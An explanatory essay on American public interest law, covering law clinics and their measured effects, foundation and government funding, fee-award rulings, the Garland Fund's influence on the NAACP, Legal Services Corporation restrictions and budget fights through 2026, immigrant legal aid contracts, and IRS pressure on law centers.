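Clinics raise the same difficulty. Students choose whether to apply, and Rothstein points out that many clinics admit them competitively. If 30 out of 100 clinic students take public interest jobs and 5 out of 100 of their classmates do, the clinic may have inspired as many as 25 students or none, because those students may have already wanted such jobs when they applied.

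Many students are interested in public interest law before they start law school. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, by Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, compared the jobs that the University of Wisconsin's law class of 1976 wanted before law school with the first jobs they took. It relied on a record of what the students had wanted rather than on graduates' memories. More than half had expressed some interest in public interest law, but earlier studies had suggested that only a small minority of students end up in such jobs. A school could therefore increase the supply of public interest lawyers a good deal just by losing fewer of the students who arrive wanting to do the work.

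Rebecca Sandefur and Jeffrey Selbin's "The Clinic Effect" (2009) examined what clinics contribute to lawyers' early professional development. According to Harvard Law School's *First Impressions*, the study used After the JD, a survey that followed almost 5,000 lawyers through roughly the first decade of their careers. Following lawyers over time shows what clinic students went on to do, but it can't by itself separate the clinic's effect from the students' reasons for enrolling.

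Some schools go further and run whole programs for future public interest lawyers. *Making Public Interest Lawyers in a Time of Crisis* (Albiston, Cummings and Abel, 2021) describes these as investments in students already seeking such careers. That is a sensible use of money, but it makes the effect of the training even harder to separate from the effect of choosing the students.

It is also unclear how much a clinic helps graduates get hired. In survey ratings reported by Harvard Law School, clinics scored 3.3 for usefulness in getting a first public interest or government job, compared with 3.6 for outside placements, 2.9 for pro bono work and 2.4 for skills courses. Kuehn (2015), in *Measuring Clinical Legal Education's Employment Outcomes*, looked for a nationwide effect on employment in general and found nothing conclusive. The relationship was positive in some years and negative in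 others, and it changed with the choice of control variables. Kuehn (2025), in *The Employment Benefits of Law Clinics and Externships*, was more confident that clinics help graduates find a first job, citing surveys of graduates and employers. Both findings can be true, because employers may like to see a clinic on a résumé even if schools with more clinics don't place more of their graduates.

Kuehn and Joy found more than sixty studies and concluded that the benefits of clinics are well established. But in *Measuring Law School Clinics*, Shanahan, Selbin and colleagues write that there is scant empirical evidence on whether clinics meet their goals. Much of the research records whether people said they valued their training, and far less of it tracks what they did afterward. On present evidence, clinics probably help willing students enter the field, but none of these studies shows that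 clinics change the minds of many unwilling students.

### Did clinics bring activism into teaching?

Critics on the right think the point was to change minds. The Philanthropy Roundtable quotes a report that Ford published at the time, on the aim to "reinforce the social consciousness of certain law students and professors." The Roundtable also lists cases in which clinics forced New Jersey to fund abortions and made Princeton's eating clubs admit women.

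The libertarian writer Walter Olson makes a better argument in *The Ford Foundation*, based on how clinics choose their clients. A free clinic always has more applicants than it can help, so somebody's politics will influence which ones it takes. He asks whether a feminist family law clinic would represent a father who can't keep up with his child support, or whether an urban clinic would help a repeatedly robbed shopkeeper get permission to carry a gun. Poor people's interests also conflict. When a clinic saves a disruptive tenant from eviction, the neighbors who have to live with him are usually poor too.

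Pincus had some sympathy with this. When other lawyers proposed turning away ordinary clients to make time for law reform, he objected that they were for the common man "as a cause, but they don't want to cope with him in person." Olson quotes the remark and credits him for it. Ferren confirms that CLEPR insisted that students help individuals with personal problems and wouldn't pay for them to advise citizen groups. In 1970 it made eleven grants for students to work as prosecutors, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to train radicals.

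Still, one of its first nine grants went to CLASP, one of the litigation centers. Ferren, who admired Pincus, wrote that Pincus hoped clinics would show students the injustices in the legal system and move them to do something about them throughout their careers. The critics are right that Pincus wanted more than vocational training.

Clinicians answer that clinical work is good education whatever the students' politics. Nicholas Katzenbach, then a Chicago law professor, told Pincus that clinics were "totally non-intellectual." Pincus replied that nothing is more intellectually demanding than solving a real person's problem while the facts keep changing. CLEA cites a Carnegie report on legal education that credited clinics with teaching practical judgment that law schools had neglected.

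The charge of indoctrination is weak if clinics mostly attract students who already share their outlook. Olson's complaint about the choice of clients still applies, because a clinic that turns people away has to choose somehow. Politicians have made the same complaint and have more power to act on it. In 2025 a House committee targeted a Northwestern clinic, though according to AALS (2025) Congress withdrew its request after law teachers protested.

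## What did dependence on funders do to the field?

An organization depends on a funder if losing that funder's money would force it to change its work or close. In the early 1970s, many public interest law centers depended on the Ford Foundation in this way. By 2004, the field got much more of its income from government, and more of its work was helping individual clients. The new money probably explains part of that change in the work, but organizations with different aims also look for different funders, and the two explanations are hard to separate using surveys.

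### Two surveys of the field

The best figures come from surveys in 1975 and 2004. The first was part of the Ford-funded study by Weisbrod, Handler and Komesar, who identified 86 centers and analyzed 72, without making clear why they left out the other 14.

Nielsen and Albiston reported the second survey in *The Organization of Public Interest Practice* (2006). They used Supreme Court briefs, directories and state records of who offered free legal services to list 4,588 organizations that might qualify. They drew 1,200 at random and kept those that employed at least one lawyer, took some part in legal cases and tried to benefit people outside the organization. That left 270, of which 221 completed the survey, a response rate of 82%. The respondents were lawyers, typically the director or head of legal services. Each telephone interview took 45 minutes, according to the University of Wisconsin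 Survey Center's *Public Interest Law Organizations Study*.

| | 1975 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations analyzed | 72 | 221 |
| Average number of lawyers | 7 | 13 |
| Average number of other staff | 5 | 40 |
| Effort spent on legal work | 60% | 63% |
| Organizations working on a single subject | 29% | 7% |
| Income from foundations | 42–43% | 21% |
| Income from federal government | 8% | 21% |
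| Income from state and local government | 1% | 28% |

Nielsen and Albiston estimate that the country had a little over 1,000 such organizations in 2000. Comparing this with the 86 from 1975 doesn't show how much the field grew, because the earlier team surveyed what it considered the core of the field and never tried to find every center.

The two studies also used different criteria for including organizations. The 1975 study covered those that relied mainly on legal tools, while the 2004 survey accepted those with as little as one part-time lawyer and an occasional court brief. A large charity with one lawyer could qualify in 2004 but not in 1975. This may explain part of the jump in other staff, and why a tenth of the 2004 organizations spent less than a fifth of their effort on legal work, while none did in 1975.

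Legal aid distorts the comparison even more. The 2004 list deliberately included legal aid offices, but the 1975 survey must have left out most of legal aid, because its centers employed only 478 lawyers in total at a time when federally funded legal aid employed thousands. In 2004, about a quarter of the organizations received money from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which Congress created in 1974 to distribute federal funds to local legal aid organizations. The LSC-funded organizations averaged almost 32 lawyers each, while the others averaged 7.75, hardly more than the 1975 average of seven.

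Most of the apparent doubling in size comes from a kind of organization that the first survey mostly didn't count. Much of the shift from foundation to government funding probably does too. The two samples are therefore less comparable on average size and sources of income than Nielsen and Albiston suggest, who consider both representative of the field in their time. The average share of effort going to housing, a staple of legal aid, rose from 5% to 12%, while the environment's share fell from 14% to 5%, as one would also expect from adding legal aid offices to the sample.

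Some of the changes are harder to explain away. The share of centers that did no research, education or outreach fell from 22% in 1975 to 5% in 2004. The 2004 survey also asked about four causes that conservative groups tend to favor, such as property rights and free markets, and these causes took up 13% of the field's effort. Some of those groups received money from businesses.

### After Ford

Ford stopped funding the three large environmental centers in 1977, so they had to replace its money within a decade of first receiving it. Ford kept supporting civil rights litigation, and a civil rights group might still be receiving its money much later. Hershkoff and Hollander describe start-up money, core support and grants to strengthen organizations, which helped these groups through the political changes of the late twentieth century. According to the Ford Foundation, it also helped establish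 pro bono work inside commercial law firms in the late 1980s.

By 2004 foundations together provided a fifth of the field's income, and state and local governments had become the largest source. The center in Madison had made the same shift by the 1980s.

Neither survey measured dependence directly, because both recorded types of income rather than individual donors. A center that got 42% of its money from one foundation would look the same as a center that got 42% from ten, though losing one grant could close only the first. Marian Wright Edelman understood this when she collected small grants from many foundations. Similarly, contracts with three state agencies are safer than a contract with one, although a governor could still cancel all three.

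Nielsen and Albiston point out that raising money takes time away from legal work and can make lawyers sensitive to their donors' wishes. The time spent doesn't seem to have grown, since organizations put about 11% of their effort into internal administration, including fundraising, compared with 12% in 1975.

### Getting the loser to pay

Fee awards offered the centers an income that did not depend on a foundation or agency renewing it. American courts normally leave each side to pay its own lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Awards of Attorneys' Fees by Federal Courts and Federal Agencies* lists the exceptions that judges developed. One, which fit the centers well, was for a plaintiff who acted as a "private attorney general" by enforcing an important public policy. But in 1975 the Supreme Court abolished that exception in *Alyeska*, the Alaska pipeline case, and left it to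 Congress to decide when losers should pay.

Congress acted quickly, authorizing fees in 1976 for people who won civil rights cases. It later passed the Equal Access to Justice Act, which covers many disputes with the federal government. Percival and Miller, in *The Role of Attorney Fee Shifting in Public Interest Litigation*, count more than 150 federal laws that allow fee awards, most of them written to encourage lawsuits that Congress thought were in the public interest. State legislatures were slower, and *Financing Public Interest Litigation* urged them to pass broad fee laws of their own, partly because a steady income would help make public interest law permanent.

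Income from court-awarded fees was not very steady. A center has to pay its lawyers for years before it wins a case, and if it loses it gets nothing. Jolls (2004), in *The Role and Functioning of Public-Interest Legal Organizations*, explains how this works in employment law. Fees are available mainly under the discrimination statutes. A partial victory can reduce the award, and since 1992 courts have not been able to add anything for the risk of losing. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour and she wins half of her cases. Courts award her $200 for each hour she spent on the winning half, so she averages $100 for each hour she worked. She can raise her average by taking only cases she is almost sure to win, but such cases rarely change the law.

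In 2001 the Supreme Court made fees harder to collect in *Buckhannon*. West Virginia had ordered a company to close its care homes because some residents couldn't have escaped from a fire without help. The company sued, and the legislature repealed the rule behind the order before a court could decide the case. Until then, most federal courts had accepted the "catalyst theory," which let plaintiffs recover fees if their lawsuit caused the other side to give in. The Supreme Court rejected that theory and required plaintiffs to win a judgment or a settlement backed by a court's authority.

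This gives a defendant who expects to lose a good reason to give in just before the judgment. A center might spend 2,000 hours challenging an agency's policy, get the policy changed and receive nothing for its work. A plaintiff who wants compensation is better protected, because changing the policy doesn't pay for past harm. FindLaw's *How a Recent Supreme Court Attorneys Fees Decision Will Dramatically Change...* counted over a hundred federal laws with this type of fee provision, including all the major civil rights laws and most of those that protect the environment and public health.

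The Court dismissed the worry that plaintiffs would stop bringing good but expensive cases as "entirely speculative and unsupported by any empirical evidence." Albiston and Nielsen (2007), in *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights*, used survey data from more than two hundred public interest organizations and concluded that it cast doubt on the Court's assumptions. Organizations that collect fees have an interest in saying that losing them hurts, but defendants' incentive to give in at the last minute is clear even without a survey.

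Fee awards freed the centers from having to please donors, but also encouraged the centers to bring certain kinds of cases and left them vulnerable to a change in the Supreme Court's position.

### Do funders decide which cases lawyers take?

Organizations with different funders clearly do different work. In the 2004 survey, those with LSC money devoted 83% of their effort to direct legal services, compared with 55% for the rest. They also had to spread their money more thinly. Their budgets averaged $3.7 million and the others' $2.9 million, but they had four times as many lawyers, which left them less than a third as much for each one. (The others also spent more on things besides legal work.)

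Jolls found a similar division among organizations that help employees. National groups such as LDF and MALDEF, which rely mainly on private donations, bring prominent cases on subjects like discrimination. Government-funded legal aid offices handle smaller matters such as unemployment benefits. She argues that having to satisfy large donors or the government makes both less useful to the people they serve. A warehouse worker cheated of a month's overtime might earn too much to qualify for legal aid and have too ordinary a case for a national group. Jolls thinks that unions, or small donors with a personal stake in the subject, would be more likely to pay for what workers need.

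Her explanation is plausible, but the pattern would look much the same if no organization had ever changed its plans for money and funders had supported groups whose aims they already shared. LDF existed to change the law, and donors who wanted that gave to it. Legal aid offices were helping individual clients long before they had federal grants.

The clearest exception is federal legal aid money. From 1996, Congress barred its recipients from class actions and several other kinds of work, so an office that gave up class actions to keep its grant was changing its behavior for money. But the 28-point gap between the two groups in the survey doesn't measure how much the rules changed what offices did, because the offices that cared most about class actions could refuse the grant and so end up in the other group.

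To show that a funder changed an organization's course, researchers have to follow the organization over time, ideally with letters and minutes that record what its leaders wanted before the money arrived. Historians have this kind of evidence for the NAACP, and they disagree about what it means.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

In 1920 Charles Garland, a 21-year-old Harvard student, refused an inheritance of about a million dollars because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away. In 1922 Baldwin set up the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, with a board of radicals and liberals.

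At the time, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching. It lobbied for a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court sided with twelve Black men whom Arkansas had sentenced to death after trials dominated by a mob. The Fund's first grants to the NAACP, about $3,400 in all, paid for newspaper advertisements supporting the bill.

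Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Fund captured the NAACP's agenda. To support this, she coded the topics discussed in the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence came up more often than labor, education or voting in every year until 1931. After that, discussion of education rose sharply.

The change followed a new policy at the Fund. Garland had told its directors not to try to control the groups they supported. But in May 1929, with money running low and few results from their grants, they stopped taking applications and decided to design projects themselves.

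James Weldon Johnson led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board. In 1924 he gave the Fund five recommendations, listing the campaign against lynching first and school funding last. In 1929 a committee of the Fund proposed spending about $300,000 on equal rights, including $10,000 for the campaign against lynching, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the board voted six to five for a version that gave nothing to that campaign and promised $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railroad cars, jury selection and housing.

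Francis also quotes letters from March 1930, when Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, was pressing Walter White of the NAACP for a revised plan. Johnson advised White that Ernst probably wanted the "legalistic" plans, "but you ought to make ours." White told Ernst that if Ernst would only say what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." When White sent the draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship."

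These letters are good evidence that the Fund had power over the NAACP. White was plainly writing as instructed, and no foundation or large donor had supported the NAACP before the Fund did. But the lines Francis quotes concern costs and legal methods and never mention schools, so they show Ernst's control over the form of the plan more clearly than his control over its subject. The minutes have a different weakness, because a board that had just won the largest grant in its history, partly for lawsuits about schools, would discuss schools a good deal whether or not it wanted to.

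### Did the NAACP want the school campaign anyway?

Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, gives a rival account in which the NAACP's own people brought the issue of schools to the Fund. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, applied in 1924 for money to study unequal schools in the South. That December, eight months after ranking school funding last, Johnson told the Fund that better schooling would help Black workers take their place in the industrial world. By 1930 the Fund had spent years supporting strikes that failed, often because employers could set white and Black workers against each other. School lawsuits looked like another way to reach the same goal.

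Witt (2025) puts this more strongly in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, writing that the lawsuits were meant to educate Black workers so that they could organize, and to bring state tax money into Black communities. The legal historian Dan Ernst (2020) summarizes another part of Witt's case in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, which is that the NAACP's leaders quietly redirected the Fund's money to an agenda they already had.

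Much of this evidence is hard to trust because it comes from people asking for money. The Fund's directors cared about labor and education, so applicants would naturally stress both. Francis adds that Du Bois supported many causes and was losing influence within the NAACP. In 1930 Du Bois complained that the Fund had carefully excluded his magazine from the grant, which would be surprising if he had inspired it.

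Other historians have changed their approach too. In *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, Goluboff (2025) recalls using the lawyer Nathan Margold's 1931 plan for the lawsuits as evidence that the NAACP took little interest in Black workers. She now calls her earlier treatment of the Fund "fleeting and piecemeal."

Both sides need the Depression to explain the final focus on schools. The 1930 plan covered four subjects. Then the Fund's investments collapsed, and by 1933 it was offering $10,000 for two of them, schools and transportation. Charles Hamilton Houston, the Black lawyer who took over the NAACP's campaign in 1934, said this was too little for a national program on both. The Fund's lack of money forced him to choose, but he, rather than the Fund, proposed concentrating on schools.

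Lynching may also have seemed less urgent. Witt reports that NAACP leaders thought lynchings had fallen sharply in the mid-1920s, partly because of the advertisements. This can't be the whole explanation, because White still put racial violence at the top of his list when Johnson asked him in January 1930 what the NAACP was doing for Black workers.

Steven Teles has a more general explanation, that organizations adapt to survive. Francis accepts that this is partly right but objects that it ignores the role of race when a Black organization bargains with white donors. The dispute matters more for judging the Fund than for deciding whether money changed the NAACP's work, since both explanations imply that it did.

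Francis also grants that the campaign against lynching shrank but did not end. The NAACP had pursued it in Congress, the courts and the White House, but later worked mainly on Congress. Even without the Fund, the NAACP would have struggled to pay for a larger campaign, because other large donors weren't interested. Most likely, its leaders had several goals, and the Fund paid for one that wasn't their top priority.

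Francis's further claim, that the NAACP never really believed the school campaign would bring equality, is harder to accept. The Fund eventually paid barely $30,000, and the lawsuits took up only about 3% of its spending. The NAACP and LDF kept suing over schools until they won *Brown* in 1954, long after that money was gone. An organization that was only going along with a donor could have stopped. But by then the NAACP had lawyers who specialized in school cases and earlier victories to build on, so even a small grant may have influenced its work for twenty years.

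## What happened when legal aid took government money?

Congress wrote its conditions for funding legal aid into law, so they are much easier to identify than what the Garland Fund wanted from the NAACP, which historians have to work out from letters and minutes. Federal funding began in 1965, and within two years elected officials were trying to stop federally funded lawyers from suing them.

### The antipoverty program

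The money came from the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. Edgar and Jean Cahn, a married couple, both lawyers, had proposed neighborhood law offices in a 1964 article. Jean Cahn had worked in one of Ford's pilot projects, in New Haven, and they argued that poor people needed lawyers who would take their side against public agencies, including the antipoverty agencies. By 1972 the legal services program cost $71.5 million a year, more than ten times what all American legal aid had spent in 1965.

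The older legal aid offices had almost never appealed a case, but the new ones took cases to the Supreme Court. In 1969 the Court stopped states from making new residents wait a year for welfare. In 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it required New York to give people a hearing before cutting off their benefits.

Poor people depend on government more than most, for income, medical care and often housing. Lawyers who looked for the cause of their clients' problems therefore often sued a state or city, and losing could cost that government a lot of money. In 1967 California Rural Legal Assistance, which represented farmworkers on a federal grant, persuaded the courts to block more than $200 million in cuts to the state's medical program for the poor. This undid part of the budget reduction that Governor Ronald Reagan had promised voters.

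That year George Murphy, a Republican senator from California, proposed barring the program's lawyers from suing government agencies. The Senate rejected the proposal. In December 1970 Reagan used his power as governor to veto the organization's grant, and his staff produced a long report accusing its lawyers of misconduct. Three judges from other states examined the charges and found them baseless, and the federal government renewed the grant.

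### A corporation to protect the lawyers

The American Bar Association and others concluded that legal aid could not stay inside an agency that answered to the president. In 1974 Congress moved it to a new private non-profit, the Legal Services Corporation (LSC). The president appoints its eleven board members and the Senate confirms them, but no more than six may belong to one party. Only the board can remove a member, and only for misconduct, neglect or incapacity. The LSC sends its budget request directly to Congress, and by law it may not interfere with a lawyer's professional duties to a client.

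Congress also barred the lawyers from working on some of the most contentious subjects, including school desegregation, the military draft and most abortion cases. President Nixon had vetoed an earlier version of the law in 1971, partly because it limited his choice of board members. The final law let the president choose the board members and Congress set the budget.

Reagan became president in 1981 and proposed abolishing the Corporation. Congress refused, but cut its budget by a quarter, from $321 million to $241 million. Reagan filled the board with temporary appointments that did not need the Senate's approval. In 1987 the board's chairman, Clark Durant, called for abolishing the Corporation. The rule against removing board members did not help, because it protected whomever the president had chosen.

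After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, the House planned to phase out the Corporation. A 1996 compromise instead cut its budget from $400 million to $278 million and added a long list of restrictions. National support centers, including the welfare law center that Ford had helped set up in 1965, lost all their LSC money. Congress put the restrictions in the annual spending bill and has kept renewing them, so it never had to repeal the protections of 1974.

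The budget has not really recovered. The 1981 budget was worth about $1.1 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2025 the Corporation received $560 million, which is roughly what it received after the 1996 cut, adjusted for inflation.

### The 1996 restrictions

Nielsen and Albiston and the Center for Effective Government's *A Challenge to Restrictions on Legal Services Programs* list the main rules. An organization that took LSC money could no longer:

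- bring class actions
- lobby, or comment on proposed regulations
- challenge welfare reform
- represent prisoners, even those awaiting trial
- represent many categories of immigrants
- defend tenants whom public housing authorities were evicting over drugs
- tell people about their rights and then offer to represent them
- collect fee awards (Congress lifted this ban in 2009)

Suppose a landlord adds an illegal $50 charge to the monthly rent of 300 tenants. A legal aid lawyer can represent any tenant who comes to her, but the landlord can refund that tenant's $50 and keep charging the other 299. A class action would put all $15,000 a month at stake in one case. The ban on fees also made it cheaper for the landlord to resist, because he no longer risked paying for the tenant's lawyer.

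The rules also cover money that doesn't come from the government. The Center for Effective Government, which opposed the rules, gives the example of South Brooklyn Legal Services. About a third of the group's $4.3 million budget came from federal funds, and taking that roughly $1.4 million restricted how it could spend the other $2.9 million.

A 1998 regulation let an organization use private money for a class action if it set up a second organization with its own premises, director, staff and budget. Only the boards could overlap. South Brooklyn calculated that separate facilities would take 8% of its budget and force it to turn away 400 clients a year, so it gave up class actions. Only a handful of the country's about 200 legal aid programs tried to set up a second organization.

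The government argued that if the same people did both kinds of work in the same office, the public would think it was paying for all of it. In 2004 a federal judge in New York held that separate accounts, separate public areas and signs would solve that problem, and that the rule's burden on the organizations violated their freedom of speech. Other charities with federal grants had long kept their advocacy separate through bookkeeping alone. But a different appeals court had already upheld the rule, and in 2006 the appeals court in New York set the judge's ruling aside, so the rule stayed in place.

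### What the Supreme Court protected

The lawyers did win one important case. Under the 1996 rules, a legal aid lawyer could help a woman whose welfare payments had stopped, but could not argue that the welfare law itself was invalid. If her case depended on that argument, the lawyer had to drop her.

In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck this rule down by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy reasoned that a legal aid lawyer speaks for the client, not the government, and that Congress was trying to keep certain arguments away from judges. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought Congress was merely declining to pay for them. In his view, a client the program turned away was no worse off than if the program had never existed.

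The ruling is narrow. If Congress funds a lawyer, it cannot forbid her to question the law her client's case depends on. It can still choose which clients and kinds of cases to fund, and the ban on class actions stayed in place.

### Two tiers of lawyers

Nielsen and Albiston concluded that the field was splitting in two. Publicly funded organizations worked almost entirely on poverty law, under the federal restrictions, while privately funded ones had more freedom and put more emphasis on large-scale change. The people with the least access to justice were therefore served by the most restricted lawyers. Few of them could choose a different lawyer, since studies suggest that as much as 80% of poor people's civil legal needs go unmet.

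They also wrote that LSC-funded organizations did no law reform and had become "another arm of the welfare state." The gap they found in direct legal services doesn't establish that. Averaged over both groups, their figure for direct services is almost the same as their figure for all legal work, including class actions. Both figures probably come from the same measure, which then wouldn't distinguish an eviction defense from a major lawsuit. A legal aid lawyer can still change the law by appealing a single client's case. The restrictions themselves are better evidence of two tiers than the survey is.

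### The case for the limits

Supporters of the limits say taxpayers shouldn't have to fund lawsuits they disagree with, especially since those lawsuits often challenge policies that elected officials had promised voters. Matthew O'Brien of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, made this argument about immigrants' lawyers. In remarks carried by the South Carolina radio station WTMA, he said that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for programs that mostly "unreasonably and unnecessarily prolong removal proceedings."

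Another argument for banning class actions is that legal aid is scarce. If most poor people with a legal problem can't get a lawyer, an office that spends a year on a class action turns away tenants who needed help that month. Whether this is a good reason depends on the case, because a successful class action may help more tenants than the office could see individually.

The most practical argument for the limits is that they saved legal aid. No one can know what Congress would have done without them, but the House had been ready to close the Corporation. With the limits in place, legislators who hated lawsuits against state governments could still vote for help with evictions and domestic violence.

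All of this justifies limits on federal money better than limits on private gifts. One argument for limiting private gifts too is that a federal grant that pays the rent frees a donor's money for a class action. But federal grants to museums and universities free donors' money in the same way, and non-profits defeated an attempt in the same period to impose similar limits on every charity with a federal grant.

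### The Corporation's budget since 2025

Legal aid programs have obeyed the restrictions for thirty years, but the White House still wants to close the Legal Services Corporation. For fiscal year 2026 it requested only $21 million, to pay for an "orderly closeout," according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Services Corporation Funding Would Be Halved by House GOP* (2025). The House Appropriations Committee proposed $300 million and its Senate counterpart $566 million. The corporation credited Hal Rogers, the Kentucky Republican in charge of the House bill, with helping to prevent its elimination.

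Congress settled on $540 million, a 3.6% cut, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *In bipartisan show of support, House passes $540M for legal services*. LASP (2026), a legal aid organization in Pennsylvania, reports that President Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026.

The same contest began again over the 2027 budget. NLADA's *Federal Budget Update* reported that the White House proposed eliminating the Corporation, while the House subcommittee offered $268 million. The Corporation had used its right to go directly to Congress to ask for $2.14 billion. Poggio (2026), in *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut*, noted that the House figure would be the lowest since 1983, even before adjusting for inflation. The full House committee approved that amount. In November the Senate committee was still working on a bill that would continue to fund the Corporation.

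The 129 organizations that the Corporation funds can't plan far ahead on this basis. An organization whose federal grant could be anything from zero to its current level will hesitate to hire a new graduate, even if Congress saves the budget in the end.

The state money that the field had come to rely on carries a similar risk. *NC budget redirects legal funds to criminal defense* (Thomas, 2026) reported that North Carolina had taken millions of dollars from civil legal aid and given it to the defense of poor people accused of crimes. Because the state has to provide criminal defense, civil legal aid was easier to cut.

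### Lawyers for immigrants

LSC-funded offices have to turn many immigrants away. The federal government has paid for some of these immigrants' legal help through other programs, which depend on contracts and grants that an administration can stop without waiting for Congress to pass a new budget.

On January 22, 2025, two days after Trump returned to office, the Justice Department told legal aid groups to "stop work immediately" in four programs for people in detention centers and immigration courts. One program had received money from Congress since 2003. The groups sued, and the department reversed the order within two weeks, according to The Texas Tribune's *Justice Department restarts legal aid programs for detained immigrants* (2025). But the government later stopped paying for help desks in the courts.

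The administration next tried to cut more than $200 million for lawyers representing children who had come to the country without their parents. Axios' *Trump plan cuts legal help for thousands of migrant kids* (2025) put the number of young people receiving this help at about 26,000. These lawyers had a stronger legal position than LSC's grantees because a 2008 anti-trafficking law requires the government to provide such children with counsel. KPBS (2025) reported that a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, ordered the government to restore the money while the case continued.

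Court victories did not restore the money in time to prevent layoffs. Paoletta (2026) describes in *First Trump Came for Immigrants. Then He Came for Their Lawyers* how the Florence Project in Arizona laid off staff and the remaining lawyers worked longer hours. RAICES, a large Texas organization, also cut staff. It blamed a shortfall of at least $10 million on interrupted federal contracts and said it was still providing direct services (RAICES, 2026). The Barbed Wire, a Texas news site, questioned why RAICES had declined a $19.5 million contract after the funding returned, and reported allegations that the group had abandoned child clients. A spokesman did not explain the refusal, but said there was good reason to be skeptical of the administration's intentions. If that skepticism was the reason, RAICES considered a government contract too risky to accept even when backed by a court order.

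By January 2026, 55% of people facing deportation in immigration court had no lawyer, according to the Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns for publicly funded counsel. Immigrants often lacked lawyers before the cuts too, so the figure doesn't measure the cuts' effect.

At the end of July 2026 the government let the main children's contract, which covered nearly 100 providers, expire (Eisner 2026, *More than 25,000 children lose previous legal protections, as federal contract ends*). On August 6 Martínez-Olguín ordered the government to pay the providers, some of whom had not been paid since the previous year. She found that it was violating her earlier order, partly by imposing new demands for data (Law360, *Feds Ordered To Pay Millions In Funds For Migrant Kids' Attys*). The government later denied withholding the money.

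The government had meanwhile begun choosing other lawyers. According to ABC News' *Law firm with ties to Trump administration declines offer* (2026), it first announced a $150 million contract for a Houston firm whose founder had served in the first Trump administration. The firm, which listed two lawyers with relevant immigration experience, turned the work down. A refugee organization with a temporary $20 million contract sent lawyers to court, where they claimed to represent children they had never met. The existing lawyers still represented the children, because a lawyer's professional duties to a client don't end when a contract does.

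A $158 million contract then went to Our Rescue, a Utah group formerly called Operation Underground Railroad. The group describes its work as helping police with sting operations and rescuing trafficking victims (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026, *Controversial group wins $158M-contract to represent unaccompanied immigrant children*). The Acacia Center for Justice, which had managed the expired contract, challenged the award before the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

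In *Acacia Center for Justice* (2026), GAO rejected the challenge on November 18. It accepted that the government urgently needed someone to represent the children, partly because Judge Martínez-Olguín had ordered it to keep the service going. The injunction the old providers had won helped to justify hiring their replacement, Our Rescue, for up to 18 months without competition. GAO never decided whether Our Rescue had relevant experience, because Acacia had raised that objection too late.

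## How have governments put pressure on privately funded lawyers?

To stop a lawyer whose salary comes from a foundation, a university or a commercial firm, officials have to threaten something else she relies on, such as her employer's tax exemption or the confidence of its donors. They can't dismiss her, as a government can dismiss its own AI officials, or attach conditions to her funding, as Congress could with the money it gave legal aid offices.

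### Tax exemption

An American charity pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. Tax-exempt status matters even more to a law center that depends on foundation grants, because a foundation that funds a group without that status has to monitor how the money is spent and report on it to the tax authorities.

In October 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stopped ruling on public interest law centers' applications for tax exemption while it studied whether suing people was a charitable activity. The Natural Resources Defense Council was waiting for its exemption, which it needed to receive the Ford Foundation's money.

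The question was fair, because both sides in a lawsuit over a pipeline may believe that the public will be better off if they win, and tax officials are badly placed to choose between them. But the oil company could already deduct its lawyers' fees as a business expense, so without the exemption the tax system would have subsidized only the company's side.

The centers fought back through politics, not the courts. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and a Senate subcommittee arranged hearings. Russell Train, who chaired President Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, defended private environmental lawsuits as a help to the government. On November 12, about five weeks after the suspension began, the IRS gave in and published guidelines. To qualify for an exemption, a center had to:

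- represent a broad public interest, not a private one
- answer to a board or committee that its own lawyers did not control
- describe its cases to the IRS every year and explain how they benefited the public
- charge no fees, except under procedures the IRS had approved
- keep clearly separate from any commercial law firm
- obey the law and the profession's ethical rules, and not disrupt the courts

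Most of these conditions had little effect on the centers. Ford had already made its grantees accept respectable boards, and the guidelines didn't limit which companies or agencies the centers could sue. But the restriction on fees did hurt them. In 1975 the IRS began to let centers accept court-awarded fees, but only up to half the cost of their legal work, averaged over five years, so even a center that won every case would have needed donors.

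The guidelines have lasted, but they protect a center only if the IRS applies them fairly. House Administration Committee Democrats' *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of turning the IRS against non-profits it considers unfriendly. The Democrats were out of power and published this two months before an election, so it is hardly neutral. Non-profits do have one protection they lacked in 1970. Since 1998, it has been a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

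### Tulane's environmental clinic

After clinics spread to most law schools, their cases began to annoy people with influence over universities. In 1996 the Japanese-owned company Shintech proposed a $700 million plastics complex in Convent, a mostly Black community on the Mississippi River in Louisiana. Residents who opposed it asked the environmental law clinic at Tulane, a private university in New Orleans, for help. Robert Kuehn directed the clinic and later did much of the research on whether clinics help graduates find jobs.

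The students and their supervisors challenged the plant's permits. In September 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency upheld some of their objections and sent the air permit back to the state. Governor Mike Foster, who wanted the plant, had threatened Tulane's tax breaks and urged business leaders to reconsider their donations to the university. Tulane refused to make the clinic drop its clients.

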